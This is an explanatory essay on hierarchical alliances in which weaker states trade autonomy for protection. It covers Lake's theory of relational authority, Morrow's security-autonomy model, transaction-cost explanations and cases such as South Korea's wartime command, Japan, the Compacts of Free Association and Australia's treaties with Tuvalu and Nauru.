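# Alliances in which weaker states trade autonomy for protection

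## What makes an alliance hierarchical

An alliance is an agreement between states to help each other fight or deter a war. In some alliances between states of very unequal strength, the stronger state, called the patron, has a say in decisions made by the weaker one, called the client state, such as whom it may ally with, who commands its troops, and which weapons or technologies it may develop. The patron gives a security guarantee, which is a promise to defend the client state if a third party attacks it. In return, the client state gives up some autonomy, meaning its freedom to set its own policy in a given field.

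South Korea's alliance with the United States is a clear case. South Korea relies on an American security guarantee and hosts American troops. A South Korean general commands its forces in peacetime, but an American four-star general would take command in a war, according to KBS World's *Передача OPCON намечена на 2028 год* (2026). American-led commands have held this wartime "operational control" (OPCON) since the Korean War of 1950–53, according to The Korea Herald's *Allies accelerate OPCON transition with 2nd-phase test next year* (2025). In December 2026 the two governments had still not settled when to hand it back or what command structure should follow, judging by The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026). Yet South Korea is also a rich democracy with its own foreign policy, and nobody would call it a colony. International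 relations has no good word for its position, because the field's usual vocabulary is based on the idea that no state commands another.

### Anarchy, and what does not follow from it

Political scientists call the international system anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states to give them orders or enforce their contracts. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the central text of neorealism, Kenneth Waltz wrote of sovereign states that "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey". *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* (Lake 2003) treats this as the standard view. If it held for every pair of states, an alliance could join states of unequal strength but could never be hierarchical.

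David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, agrees that the international system as a whole is anarchic by definition, because it has no world government. But Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, calls it a "fallacy of division" to conclude that every relation inside the system is anarchic too. This fallacy assumes that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A town without a mayor, for example, can still have employers with authority over their employees.

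Waltz allowed that real societies mix anarchy and hierarchy in various proportions, but argued that the great powers define the structure of international politics and answer to nobody. A follower of Waltz can therefore accept every example of hierarchy that Lake gives and reply that they all concern small states, so nothing important changes. Lake raised this objection to his own argument in 2003, and could then offer little in reply beyond the promise of better theories and data. The objection may well succeed as a defence of Waltz's account of great-power rivalry, but it does not help with unequal alliances, where the small state's position is what needs explaining.

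### Sovereignty, field by field

The standard view rests on the belief that sovereignty is all or nothing. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, called it indivisible, though he also noted many exceptions. Lake builds on these exceptions, many of which another political scientist, Stephen Krasner, had catalogued. Outsiders have set terms for how states treat their minorities, run their finances and design their constitutions. Diplomats once had names for such arrangements. Before the Versailles peace conference, W. W. Willoughby and C. G. Fenwick prepared a list for President Woodrow Wilson of ten types of polity with restricted sovereignty or colonial autonomy, including vassal states and neutralized states. Such labels became impolite after the Second World War, but Lake objects that the restrictions themselves continued.

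Lake himself asks, for each field of policy, who has the final decision. No agreement covers every circumstance, so someone must have the right to decide what it leaves open. These rights are called residual rights of control. Hierarchy is therefore a matter of degree. If a patron may regulate five kinds of action by its client state and later acquires the right to regulate eight, Lake would say that its hierarchy has increased. A government might accept, for instance, that its patron can forbid it to ally with others, but deny that the patron can order it into a war.

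The degree of hierarchy can differ between security and economics. Lake describes American–Saudi relations after the 1991 Gulf War as fairly hierarchical in security, with little hierarchy in economics. He also cites work by Kathleen Hancock suggesting that Russia's relations with its neighbours are more hierarchical in economics than in security.

### Authority that rests on an exchange

A hierarchy in Lake's sense requires the patron to have authority over the client state, not just control. Authority here means a right to issue certain commands, which the client recognises a duty to obey. Since no law above states could confer this right, Lake derives it from a bargain and calls it relational authority. The patron supplies order, which includes protection from violence and some assurance that others will respect property and keep promises. The client values that order enough to comply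 with the demands that come with it, and regards those demands as legitimate.

A dominant state's authority over its ally differs from an official's authority under law. When Arnold Schwarzenegger won California's recall election, he acquired the powers of a governor because the office already existed. No such office exists among states. President Syngman Rhee gave General Douglas MacArthur command over South Korean troops in a letter on 14 July 1950, according to the campaigners' account in OhmyNews, *편지 한 통도 보내기 어려운 현실, 한국 땅의 주한미군에게* (2026). Rhee wrote under duress from the North Korean invasion, not from Washington. The same account criticizes conservative governments in Seoul for later postponing the agreed date for taking back wartime control. Those postponements look much like continuing consent.

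Coercion is different again, because an order of the form "do this, or die" may get obedience but creates no obligation. Lake allows the patron's power to be visible, even prominent, but he requires that the client state, or at least the wider community under the same patron, accept the patron's right to punish disobedience. His example is the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The Organization of American States backed it and within days created an Inter-American Peace Force, which later served under Brazilian command. The Latin American contingent never reached 14 per cent of the size of the American one, so its value was symbolic, and the symbolism is what matters to Lake. A sceptic could answer that the United States' neighbours had good reasons not to oppose it.

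Authority is more than influence. A government follows advice because the reasons persuade it, but it can obey a command without being persuaded. Lake measures a patron's authority by how far its orders can depart from what the client state would prefer before the client stops complying voluntarily. A patron that can order only what its client would have done anyway has very little authority, however friendly their relations.

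This definition is clear but hard to apply. Where a patron's authority is well established, the client state anticipates the patron's wishes or comes to share them, and no one ever issues an order. An observer sees two governments in agreement but cannot tell whether habit, fear or common interest explains it. Lake admits that authority often becomes visible only when a client state defies it, by which time it has begun to break down.

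It is also unclear who in the weaker state consents. Lake (2009) treated its citizens as the party to the bargain. In his later book, *Indirect Rule* (2024), a friendly group inside the client state adopts the policies that the patron prefers, and the patron supports that group in return. On this account, the relationship can be a genuine exchange for the people in office but closer to an imposition for everyone else.

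### From alliance to empire

Lake's 2003 essay places security relations on a continuum that includes a few historically familiar forms. The weaker state gives up more at each step.

| Form | What the weaker state gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | No decision-making authority; each member even interprets its own obligations | France and Russia before 1914 |
| Sphere of influence | Freedom to cooperate on security with third parties | Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine |
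| Protectorate | Control over most of its foreign affairs | The Federated States of Micronesia after 1986 |
| Informal empire | Also those domestic decisions that bear on security | Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union |
| Empire | Nearly all decisions | The European colonial empires |

The Franco-Russian alliance illustrates the difference between dependence and hierarchy. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984) judges that France depended on Russia more than Russia depended on France, so France had to tighten the alliance by raising its own commitment. France's dependence gave Russia the better bargaining position, but not the right to give France orders.

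Under the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the hemisphere, a Latin American state could run most of its affairs as it liked but could not bring in a rival great power. Micronesia, a group of islands in the western Pacific, gave up much more autonomy. The reference article *Protectorates and Spheres of Influence* confines American protectorates "as traditionally defined" to the Caribbean, apart from a brief episode in Hawaii in 1893. Lake classifies these relationships by who makes the decisions rather than by their official title.

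Eastern Europe fits this scale poorly. Lake lists the Soviet bloc as a form of hierarchy, but he also says that restrictions resting entirely on coercion are not authoritative, and it is far from obvious that Poles or Hungarians thought Moscow had a right to command them. The scale can rank how much a dominant state controls, but judging whether that control is legitimate requires separate evidence in each case.

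A second difficulty is that a client state can give up one major power while keeping many lesser ones, rather than ceding them in a fixed order. South Korea conducts its own diplomacy, which puts it well short of a protectorate, but it has accepted foreign command of its army in wartime, which is more than a sphere of influence requires. Lake's definition counts the actions that a patron may regulate, so it gives no extra weight to a major one such as commanding the army.

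### Equal alliances, federations and empires

An alliance is hierarchical when one member has the right to command the others. Neither the text of the treaty nor the size of the armies determines whether it has that right. NATO's members are formally equal, but Lake finds American authority in the alliance's military structure, above all in the post of Supreme Allied Commander Europe, which always goes to an American general who reports to the president. He also finds it in the bilateral agreements under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949, which required countries that took American aid to grant bases and operating rights.

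Another sign of hierarchy is whether the two states could swap roles. For decades, both armies in South Korea have based their plans on Korean troops serving under an American general. The existing plan for the combined command would put a Korean general in charge, with an American as deputy. The Korea Times reports that observers attribute Washington's reluctance about the plan partly to discomfort with American forces serving under an ally, which would be unprecedented in the alliance. The two sides have suggested separate parallel commands as an alternative.

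Members of a federation also give up authority, but they give it to a common government in which they share, as the self-governing Australian colonies did when they formed the Commonwealth of Australia in 1901. A client state has no vote in its patron's legislature, but it remains a separate state with the right to sign treaties and, in principle, to renegotiate the bargain.

A colony in a formal empire is subordinate to the ruling state in security, economics and politics, and has no international personality of its own. John Ikenberry, in a review of Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2011), summarizes the book as arguing that colonialism and modern alliances differ in how much sovereignty the weaker side signs over, which makes the difference one of degree. This probably understates the difference, because a government that can still negotiate in its own name is in a different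 position from one that cannot, even if both have surrendered many powers.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies have two standing fears, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment means that an ally fails to help when needed, whether it changes sides, leaves the alliance or breaks its promise. Entrapment means being drawn into an ally's war over interests one does not share. Snyder made the pair famous in 1984, though he credits the concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981).

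Snyder showed how the remedies conflict. A firm commitment reassures an ally, but it may also make the ally more reckless, and it closes off other partners. A vague commitment preserves leverage over the ally but leaves it unsure whether help will come. Snyder called this the alliance security dilemma and thought it was milder in the Cold War than in the decade before 1914. In that earlier period, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that closer alignment with France and Russia was provoking Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he conciliated Germany.

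Unequal allies do not fear abandonment and entrapment equally. In Snyder's account, NATO's European members depended directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. Either side can be entrapped, or drawn into the other's conflict. Lake notes that a patron with bases in a client state can make that state a target by attacking from its territory, as happened to Saudi Arabia in 1991. A weak state can also entrap a strong one, though scholars dispute how often this happens. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, reports that recent scholars find hardly any cases, because patrons can narrow the conditions under which a treaty obliges them to fight. Using the crisis that led to the Crimean War, he argues that these scholars have overlooked one kind of entrapment, in which a threatened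 client state deliberately makes its own defeat likely so that its protector feels compelled to intervene.

South Korea fears both being drawn into its ally's war and being abandoned, and taking back wartime command might ease the first fear but feed the second. Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *Delayed security talks expose alliance rift* describes Seoul as anxious to stay out of a military confrontation between Washington and Beijing, and Washington as worried that a transfer of command would limit what its forces in Korea can do. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in November 2026 that President Trump sees the transfer as a way to pull American troops out, according to The Korea Times' *Trump may view OPCON transfer as path to US troop withdrawal* (2026). Joseph Yun, a former acting American ambassador in Seoul, expects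 the troops to stay. But in The Korea Times' *OPCON transfer unlikely during Trump's term, ex-US diplomat says* (2026), he calls it "impossible" for South Koreans to regain control without weakening the alliance. He adds that a little weakening may be acceptable if their own forces are good enough, and that this is for South Korea to decide.

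## How security is exchanged for autonomy

Yun's remark about South Korea assumes that a government can weigh command of its army against protection and accept slightly less of one for more of the other. James Morrow, an American political scientist, built a general theory on that assumption in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991). He offered it as an alternative to the standard view that states ally because they are stronger together.

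### Pooling strength

In the standard view of alliances, which political scientists call capability aggregation, each ally brings soldiers, ships and money, and the alliance is worth roughly their total. In Hans Morgenthau's balance-of-power theory, states combine to offset a rising power and have no reason to stay together once the danger has passed. The alliance of France and Russia against Germany before 1914 fits this view fairly well.

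Pooling armies works less well when one ally is far stronger. As *Trade and asymmetric alliances* points out, a weak ally often adds little to a powerful state's security and may increase its risk of having to fight. A powerful state that cared only about combining armies would reject most such partners. A weak ally may occupy a useful place, such as an island near a rival's coast, but then the stronger state wants to use its territory, which is a different exchange from pooling armies.

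The article's own explanation is that powerful states have reason to protect their trade from interference by other governments and from internal conflict, and an alliance is one way to do so. This could explain an unequal alliance even if the weaker state gave up no autonomy. It is compatible with Morrow's explanation, though, because a patron that protects its trade with a client state has reason to want some say in how that state runs its affairs.

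Some treaties only promise help in a war, while others also set up peacetime machinery such as joint organizations or bases, which political scientists call institutionalization. In *Putting Power on Paper*, Turney studied bilateral treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that those between very unequal partners included such machinery more often, and had more of it. This is another problem for the pooled-strength view, because if allies mainly combined their forces, one would expect the most machinery between near equals. Turney explains the finding by adapting Morrow's theory. The strong partner gets a longer reach for its foreign policy, the weak partner gets a guarantee, and both want the arrangement in writing.

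Morrow argued that balance-of-power theorists had generalized the pooled-strength view from a special case. They imagine a world of several great powers of similar strength and ignore the minor powers, which are too weak to tip the balance. In that world, every possible alliance joins equals, so pooling strength is the only reason to form one.

### Trading one good for another

In Morrow's model, every state wants both security and autonomy. Security is a state's ability to preserve the existing arrangements it likes, such as its borders. Autonomy is "the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo". This is narrower than the freedom to set one's own policy, but the two usually go together. A government that lets a patron use its ports or steer its diplomacy gives the patron more ways to change things abroad and keeps fewer for itself.

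States start with different amounts of security and autonomy. A small state next to a large enemy has very little security, however much it spends on its army, but it still controls its ports, airfields and foreign policy. A great power may be quite safe at home but lack airbases in distant regions where it has ambitions. People usually value an extra unit of something more when they have little of it, and governments plausibly do too. So the small state will give up a good deal of autonomy for some extra security, while the great power would rather gain autonomy than more security.

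Two states can both gain from a trade when they value goods differently. The great power promises to defend the small state, which may require few additional resources if the great power already has the forces. In return, the small state offers bases from which its ally can project power, or influence over its own foreign and domestic policies. This exchange does not require either side to be generous or deceived, or the small state to have a useful army.

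Morrow calls an alliance asymmetric when one ally gains security and the other gains autonomy, and symmetric when both gain the same good. The definition depends on what the allies gain, not on their size, but Miyaoka notes in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that Morrow expected unequal strength in most asymmetric alliances. Morrow counted NATO among these, even though its members were also resisting a common enemy, so an alliance can balance against a threat and still be a trade between unequal partners.

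The group also includes some alliances between a weak state and the power that threatens it. The weak state makes concessions, and the threat ends. Morrow's model treats this as the same kind of trade as making concessions for protection against a third party, because the weak state ends up safer and the strong one freer to act. Most people would see an important difference between seeking protection and giving in to a threat. Lake's distinction between authority and coercion captures that difference, but Morrow's two goods, security and autonomy, do not. Finding that an alliance fits Morrow's model is therefore no evidence that the client state entered it willingly.

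### The price of a guarantee

To see what the two sides have to bargain over, suppose that a client state values each unit of security at 3 and each unit of autonomy at 1, while its patron values both at 1. A guarantee would give the client 2 units of security, and the patron would lose 1.

The guarantee is worth 2 × 3 = 6 to the client, so the client gains if it gives up less than 6 units of autonomy. The patron must receive more than 1 unit to outweigh the burden of providing the guarantee, so both gain from any transfer between 1 and 6 units. If the client gives up 2 units, it gains 4 and the patron gains 1; if it gives up 5, it gains 1 and the patron gains 4. The total gain is 5 in both cases, and the amount of autonomy transferred determines only how the two states divide it.

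Now suppose a rival patron offers an equally good guarantee in exchange for 4 units of autonomy. The client would gain 6 − 4 = 2 by accepting, so it will not give the first patron more than 4 units. The client therefore keeps at least 2 of the 5 units of gain without accepting the rival's offer or even threatening to.

As a general rule, the client's concessions must benefit the patron more than the guarantee burdens it, and they must hurt the client less than it gains from choosing the guarantee over its best alternative. The table applies this rule to some variations on the example.

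| Situation | The patron needs more than | The client will pay at most |
|---|---|---|
| No rival patron | 1 | 6 |
| A rival offers the same guarantee for 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The rival still asks 4, but its weaker promise gives only 1.5 units of security | 1 | 5.5 |
| No rival, but the client's own army already provides 1 of the 2 units | 1 | 3 |
| No rival, but the client values each unit of autonomy at 2 | 1 | 3 |
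| A rival asks 4, and defending the client would cost the first patron 5 | 5 | 4 (no deal) |

A rival patron helps the client much less if its promise is doubtful. A client that can partly defend itself gives up less autonomy even when it still wants the guarantee, because the patron is providing less of its security. Greater danger need not increase the amount of autonomy the client gives up. If the client came to value security at 4 instead of 3, the guarantee would be worth 8 to it, but if a rival patron still asked for 4 in autonomy, the client would still give up only 4.

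Benson (2013) traces the gain to avoiding war. An alliance that deters an attack spares its members the losses they would otherwise expect from a war, and they can divide what they save. Benson compares such a treaty to an insurance contract, which specifies what the policyholder will receive after an accident. On this account, the allies would gain even if they valued security and autonomy identically. In the example, if the client valued security at only 1, the guarantee would still be worth 2 to it, and the patron would give up only 1 to provide it. Differences in what the allies want enlarge the gain but are not its only source.

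*The cost of security* (Johnson, 2015) offers some evidence on when states concede more to an ally. It models a threatened state that bargains with a possible defender over concessions before dealing with its challenger. Johnson tested the model on concessions that states had promised in alliance treaties, in what he describes as the first large statistical study of the subject. States conceded more when they were unlikely to defeat their challenger alone, and when the ally greatly improved their chances of winning. For Johnson, the client's strength matters relative to its challenger, so a rich and well-armed state with a much stronger neighbour may have to concede more than a poor one whose neighbours are weak.

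Johnson's data cover only the concessions that governments wrote into their treaties. They leave out informal concessions, such as a client quietly dropping a policy its patron dislikes.

The example simplifies in other ways. Nobody has measured autonomy in units, and a client would surely give up a disused airfield more readily than command of its army. The patron and client may also value the same concession differently. A harbour, for instance, may be worth far more to a distant navy than to the local fishermen. The example also assumes that the agreed terms stay fixed, but a patron may demand more once the client depends on it.

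### Which alliances last longer

Morrow tested his theory on 164 alliances that states formed between 1815 and 1965.

| Period | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Asymmetric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth century | 26 | 16 | 38% |
| Twentieth century | 62 | 60 | 49% |

In both centuries, asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average than symmetric ones.

Morrow used the counts to reconcile balance-of-power theory with its main rival, power transition theory, in which one dominant state leads a large and lasting coalition of lesser powers who share its ideology. Scholars generally think that the balance of power describes the nineteenth century better and power transition the twentieth. A system of near equals should produce mostly symmetric alliances, while a system with a dominant state should produce more asymmetric ones. The share of asymmetric alliances did rise in the twentieth century,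 but only slightly. If the true share had been the same in both centuries, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Symmetric alliances also remained slightly more numerous in the twentieth century, so the counts give little support to the idea that trades between strong and weak states became the norm.

The finding on duration is more important for the theory, because the pooled-strength view gives no reason to expect it. When two allies pool their armies, a change in either one's strength alters what it contributes, and they have to renegotiate who gets what. Morrow argued that an asymmetric alliance does not have this problem when the weaker ally's strength changes. A harbour is equally useful to the patron whether the client's army has ten divisions or five, and the client's safety depends mainly on the patron's forces, so the trade can continue as before.

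A later study, *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997), used more data and compared Morrow's explanation with others. It covers 207 alliances and uses a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an alliance still in force in a given year will end that year. The main elements of Morrow's trade-off between security and autonomy had the effects his theory implies, as did those of a theory based on domestic politics. The results for pooled strength were mixed, with some support for one hypothesis but a significant effect in the wrong direction for another variable. Alliances also became more likely to dissolve as they aged, which makes it harder to attribute the long lives of unequal alliances to habit.

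However, an alliance can also last because the weaker member is unable to leave. Both data sets end before 1989, so they record the Soviet Union's alliances in Eastern Europe as lasting and omit their sudden collapse. The evidence supports Morrow's claim that unequal alliances are durable, but it doesn't show whether weaker members stay because they are content with the trade or because they fear the consequences of ending it.

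### How much control a patron seeks

In Morrow's model, the patron always prefers more autonomy, which, taken literally, implies that it should take as much control as the client will accept. Yet the United States has never tried to govern most of its allies, including some that could hardly have refused.

Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, explains a patron's restraint by the costs of control. The patron's partner may behave opportunistically, taking the benefits of the alliance and then breaking the spirit of the deal. More control reduces the patron's expected losses from opportunism but raises its governance costs, which are the troops, subsidies, concessions and repression needed to keep control. The patron looks for the arrangement that minimizes the sum of the two. Lake illustrates the theory with the American and Soviet blocs after 1945.

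The idea came from economics. In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when their owners could buy everything they need on the market. Oliver Williamson later worked out an answer. *The Correlates of Subordination* (Wig, 2011) explains it with the example of a factory that makes bottles for the brewer Heineken. If the factory buys equipment that can only make Heineken bottles, Heineken can later insist on a lower price, because the factory has no other customer for them. The factory's owners can foresee this, so they may refuse to invest, even though both companies would benefit. Heineken can solve this problem by buying the factory.

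A detailed contract would also solve the problem if people could foresee everything that might happen, as would a promise to deal fairly with surprises if people could be relied on to keep it. Williamson's theory applies because neither condition holds. He expected firms to replace markets where investments are specific to one partner, where the partner or the outside world is unpredictable, and where the two deal with each other often enough to justify the expense of a joint organization.

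States have the same difficulty, and it is worse for them because no court can enforce their contracts. A patron that builds an air base in a client state cannot move the runway elsewhere. Once the patron has paid for the base, the client may raise the rent, forbid the patron to use the base in a crisis, or provoke a neighbour in the belief that the patron will have to join the fight. A right to command the client's forces, or to veto its other alliances, protects the patron against some of these risks.

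The following figures, which are invented, show how the two costs combine.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from opportunism | Governance costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose alliance | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Alliance in which the patron commands the client's forces | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Empire | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Here the patron prefers to command the client's forces without ruling the country. If the client became more trustworthy, so that the expected losses fell to 3, 2 and 1, the totals would be 4, 5 and 13. A loose alliance would then have the lowest total, and the patron would give back command voluntarily.

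Lake and Morrow therefore disagree about why patrons want control. In Morrow's model, control is what the patron gets in return for protection, while in Lake's it is a safeguard that the patron would give up if it could trust its partner. Lake also assumes that states value a security arrangement only for the security it produces, so self-rule has no value in itself. A client's attachment to self-rule matters indirectly, because a resentful client takes more resources to govern.

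In practice, one concession may both compensate the patron and reduce the cost of its guarantee. In the last row of the price table, the guarantee would cost the patron 5 while a rival was asking only 4, so the patron and client could not agree. Suppose most of that cost came from the risk that the client would start a war. If the client gave its patron a veto over going to war and the cost fell to 1, a deal would become possible. An observer who saw only the finished treaty could correctly describe the veto either as what the client gave in exchange for protection or as the condition that made the patron willing to provide it.

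Wig asks why states form hierarchies at all, since hierarchy burdens both sides. A strong state that can get what it wants without a hierarchy should avoid the expense of building one, and a weak state should comply early to avoid being subordinated. The transaction-cost answer is that a patron about to build bases or make war plans needs to know that the weak state will still comply next year, and compliance today does not guarantee that. Lake's reasoning implies that the weaker state is safer under a patron than on its own as long as the patron coerces it less than its enemy would have, which is not a hard condition to meet.

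### Testing the transaction-cost theory

Scholars had tested this theory only with case studies until Wig wrote his master's thesis at the University of Oslo. He studied pairs of allied states between 1815 and 2003, classified their alliance designs as hierarchical or egalitarian, and used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, to see which conditions were associated with hierarchy.

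Most of the hypotheses that Wig derived from the theory failed. But hierarchy was more likely when the stronger state had reason to fear being drawn into its partner's conflicts, when the two had different political institutions, when one had ruled the other as a colony, and when they differed greatly in size and power. A model with the successful transaction-cost variables predicted alliance design better than one based on more conventional theories. He concludes that either the theory is weak or testing it requires better measures and data than scholars had.

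The result on entrapment supports Lake's theory most, since it concerns the danger that control is supposed to reduce. The other results do less to set his theory apart. Almost any theory, including Morrow's, would predict more hierarchy between a very strong state and a very weak one. A former colonial power may keep control because its officers and bases are already there, which lowers its governance costs, but a historian could give the same explanation without mentioning transaction costs. Wig also had to use rough proxies for things like opportunism that nobody can observe directly. And because his data contain only alliances between recognized states, he cannot use them to explain why a patron would choose an alliance over a protectorate or a colony, which is a large part of what Lake's theory addresses.

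Research on treaty design also supports Lake only in part. *Reputation, symmetry, and alliance design* argues that states worried about a partner's history of breaking alliances should be more willing to add burdensome safeguards, such as more precise obligations and more institutions. This agrees with Lake, but the article predicts the effect mainly between states of similar power, because they depend on each other's support and so have more to lose from a broken promise. A patron that barely needs its client's army can tolerate some unreliability. Lake would have to reply that an unreliable client can hurt its patron in other ways, above all by dragging it into a war.

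Leppo studied bilateral defence alliances since the Second World War in a dissertation and found that as the weaker state became more reliable, the alliance's institutionalization first fell and then rose. The fall fits Lake's theory, since a patron has less need to supervise a partner it trusts. The later rise is harder to reconcile with the theory. Perhaps patrons build joint institutions with their most reliable clients in order to do more with them, rather than to prevent cheating. Institutionalization is also an imperfect measure of control, because a joint headquarters can give the weaker ally a say in decisions as well as giving the stronger one command.

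### Japan as a client that adds strength

Miyaoka, a political scientist at Keio University in Tokyo, objects that the weaker states in Morrow's account contribute only autonomy, while real ones also contribute strength. The United States has asked for both since 1948, when the Senate's Vandenberg Resolution called for allies to practise "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". The Japan–US Security Treaty of 1960 repeats the phrase, commits the United States to act against an attack on territory under Japan's administration, and grants American forces the use of bases in Japan.

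Miyaoka describes the alliance as having two layers. In the unequal layer, Japan provides bases and the United States provides nuclear deterrence and the ability to strike an enemy's territory. In the more equal layer, both provide defensive forces and logistics. Japan thus receives security and gives both security and autonomy in return. This account refines Morrow's definition, which does not allow for an alliance in which one side gains both goods. It also restores part of the view that allies pool their strength.

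Japan's military contribution has also grown. Its military spending in yen rose in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s except the 2000s. The two governments' 1978 guidelines for defence cooperation focused on an attack on Japan itself, and the 1997 guidelines added crises in the surrounding area. After 2001, Japan sent forces to the Indian Ocean and Iraq to provide logistical support and humanitarian help. In 2014, the cabinet partly accepted a right to help defend other countries, and the 2015 guidelines put this into practice.

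According to Morrow, an ally whose military capabilities grow should ask for more autonomy. Miyaoka finds little sign of this in Japan, which gave the United States more military help without getting much autonomy back. The area of American bases fell sharply in the 1950s but changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Most of the large bases in Okinawa stayed after the United States returned the islands in 1972. Japan began sharing the cost of stationing American troops in 1978. Those payments peaked in 1999, but its spending on rearranging the American forces has grown since 2007.

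This is a difficulty for Morrow, but probably a smaller one than it first appears. In Johnson's study, a state's strength relative to its potential enemies determined the size of its concessions, and Japan's spending in yen does not measure that. If those enemies gained strength faster than Japan did, Japan may have needed its patron as much as ever. Base area and payments are also indirect measures of autonomy. A government can pay more for the same bases while gaining a greater say in how foreign troops use them, or pay less while losing some of that say.

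Miyaoka suggests some reasons why the bases have remained. The alliance has taken on more missions, and the Americans worry that they would struggle to recover a base once they had given it up. He also suggests that a base benefits both sides. Japanese governments see the American troops as a tripwire, since an attack that killed them would probably bring the United States into the war. If so, Japan gives up some autonomy by providing land for a base but makes the American guarantee more believable, and asking for the land back would weaken its protection.

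*With or without you* (2025) describes junior allies as willing to trade some autonomy for a great power's protection while still wanting to limit their dependence on it. When the same base provides the protection and creates the dependence, a government cannot easily reduce one without the other. This makes the exchange more complicated than a client handing over one good and receiving another, and it suggests why a stronger client might not ask for better terms.

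## What treaties of protection sign away, and what holds the patron to them

Some states much smaller than Japan have signed treaties that list what they may no longer do. The trade of autonomy for protection is easier to see in these treaties than in Japan's treaty with the United States, which has no such list.

### The Compacts of Free Association

The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau are island countries in the western Pacific that together have about 200,000 people. After the Second World War, the United States governed them as part of a United Nations trust territory. In 1978 they turned down American territorial status, and each later negotiated a Compact of Free Association, under which it is a sovereign member of the United Nations but the United States runs its defence. The first two Compacts took effect in 1986 and Palau's in 1994, according to the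 Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024).

The *Compact of Free Association* between the United States and the Marshall Islands, as amended in 2003 (U.S. Department of State, 2003), gives the United States "full authority and responsibility for security and defense matters" in the islands. In return, the United States must defend the Marshallese as it defends its own citizens, a firmer promise than the one in NATO's treaty, under which each member takes the action it thinks necessary. The United States may also bar every other country's armed forces from the islands, a power American officials call strategic denial.

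The "defense veto" is the most far-reaching clause. The Marshallese government may not take any action that the United States determines, after consultation, to be incompatible with American authority over defence. Only senior officials from several American departments may make this determination, and the Marshallese may take their objections to the secretaries of state and defence in person. These steps can delay a veto, but the United States makes the final decision and so, in Lake's terms, holds the residual rights of control.

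The Marshall Islands also kept much of its autonomy. It makes its own treaties, though it must consult the United States on foreign affairs, and it regulates its own communications. The United States may not name it as a party to a declaration of war without its consent. The United States, which tested nuclear weapons there 67 times between 1946 and 1958, may not do so again. If American forces want more land, they must request it, and the Marshallese only have to consider the request "sympathetically".

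Palau gave up more on this last point. Under the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-658* (1986), the United States may designate a site it wants for defence. Palau may then offer one alternative, but if the United States finds that site unacceptable, Palau must provide the original one.

The islands get money and a right to migrate in addition to protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Compacts of Free Association* (2025) puts the grants and trust fund contributions for 2024–43 at about $2.3 billion for the Marshall Islands, $3.3 billion for Micronesia and $0.9 billion for Palau. Citizens of all three countries may live and work in the United States, and more than 94,000 islanders do, including children born there. None of the three has an army, but over 1,000 of their citizens serve in the American forces.

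The right to migrate is probably worth more to many islanders than the guarantee is, but it may weaken the countries they leave. Micronesia's population fell 26 per cent between its 2010 and 2023 censuses, and the Marshall Islands has lost 20 per cent of its people since 2011, according to *Compacts of Free Association* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

### Australia's treaties with Tuvalu and Nauru

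Tuvalu is a country of about 10,000 people on low coral islands threatened by rising seas. Its 2023 treaty with Australia set up the Falepili Union, named after a Tuvaluan word for good neighbourliness and mutual care. In the treaty, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) as *Treaty text Falepili Union*, Australia promises to help if Tuvalu asks for it during a major natural disaster, an international public health emergency or military aggression. Australia also accepts that Tuvalu will remain a state even if it loses land to the sea. Up to 280 Tuvaluans a year may move to Australia, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Entry into force of historic Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union*.

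In return, Tuvalu must "mutually agree" with Australia on any security arrangement with another state or "entity", a word broad enough to include a company. Under the treaty, security covers policing, border protection, cyber security, ports, telecommunications and energy infrastructure. Tuvalu would therefore need Australia's consent to have a foreign company build its mobile network.

The Strategist's *The Falepili Union and the question of Pacific sovereignty* rejects the literal reading of "mutually", under which Australia would need Tuvalu's consent too, because nobody expects Tuvalu to have a say over AUKUS, Australia's submarine and technology pact with Britain and the United States. DFAT's *Explanatory memorandum Falepili Union between Tuvalu and Australia* describes the clause more mildly, as giving Australia "insight" into Tuvalu's dealings with third parties, but the treaty requires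 Tuvalu to get Australia's agreement, not just inform it.

Nauru, another small Pacific island state, signed a similar treaty with Australia in December 2024. DFAT's *Nauru-Australia treaty between Australia and Nauru* requires Australia's agreement to foreign involvement in Nauru's security, banking and telecommunications, but only consultation on ports, aviation and energy. Nauru also promises that no third party will use any of this infrastructure for security purposes.

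Australia promises Nauru much weaker protection than it promises Tuvalu. If something threatens Australia or Nauru, the two must consult and "consider whether any measures should be taken", and an analysis submitted to the Parliament of Australia gives the same interpretation of the clause. Nauru's main benefits are financial, including A$100 million for its budget over five years and a branch of the Commonwealth Bank to replace a bank that was leaving, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Nauru-Australia Treaty*. Australia added A$40 million for policing. Morrow's model doesn't account for this exchange, since Nauru gave up some of its autonomy mostly for money and a bank. Still, a country without a bank has trouble paying for imports, so Nauru may have feared losing its bank as much as other states fear invasion.

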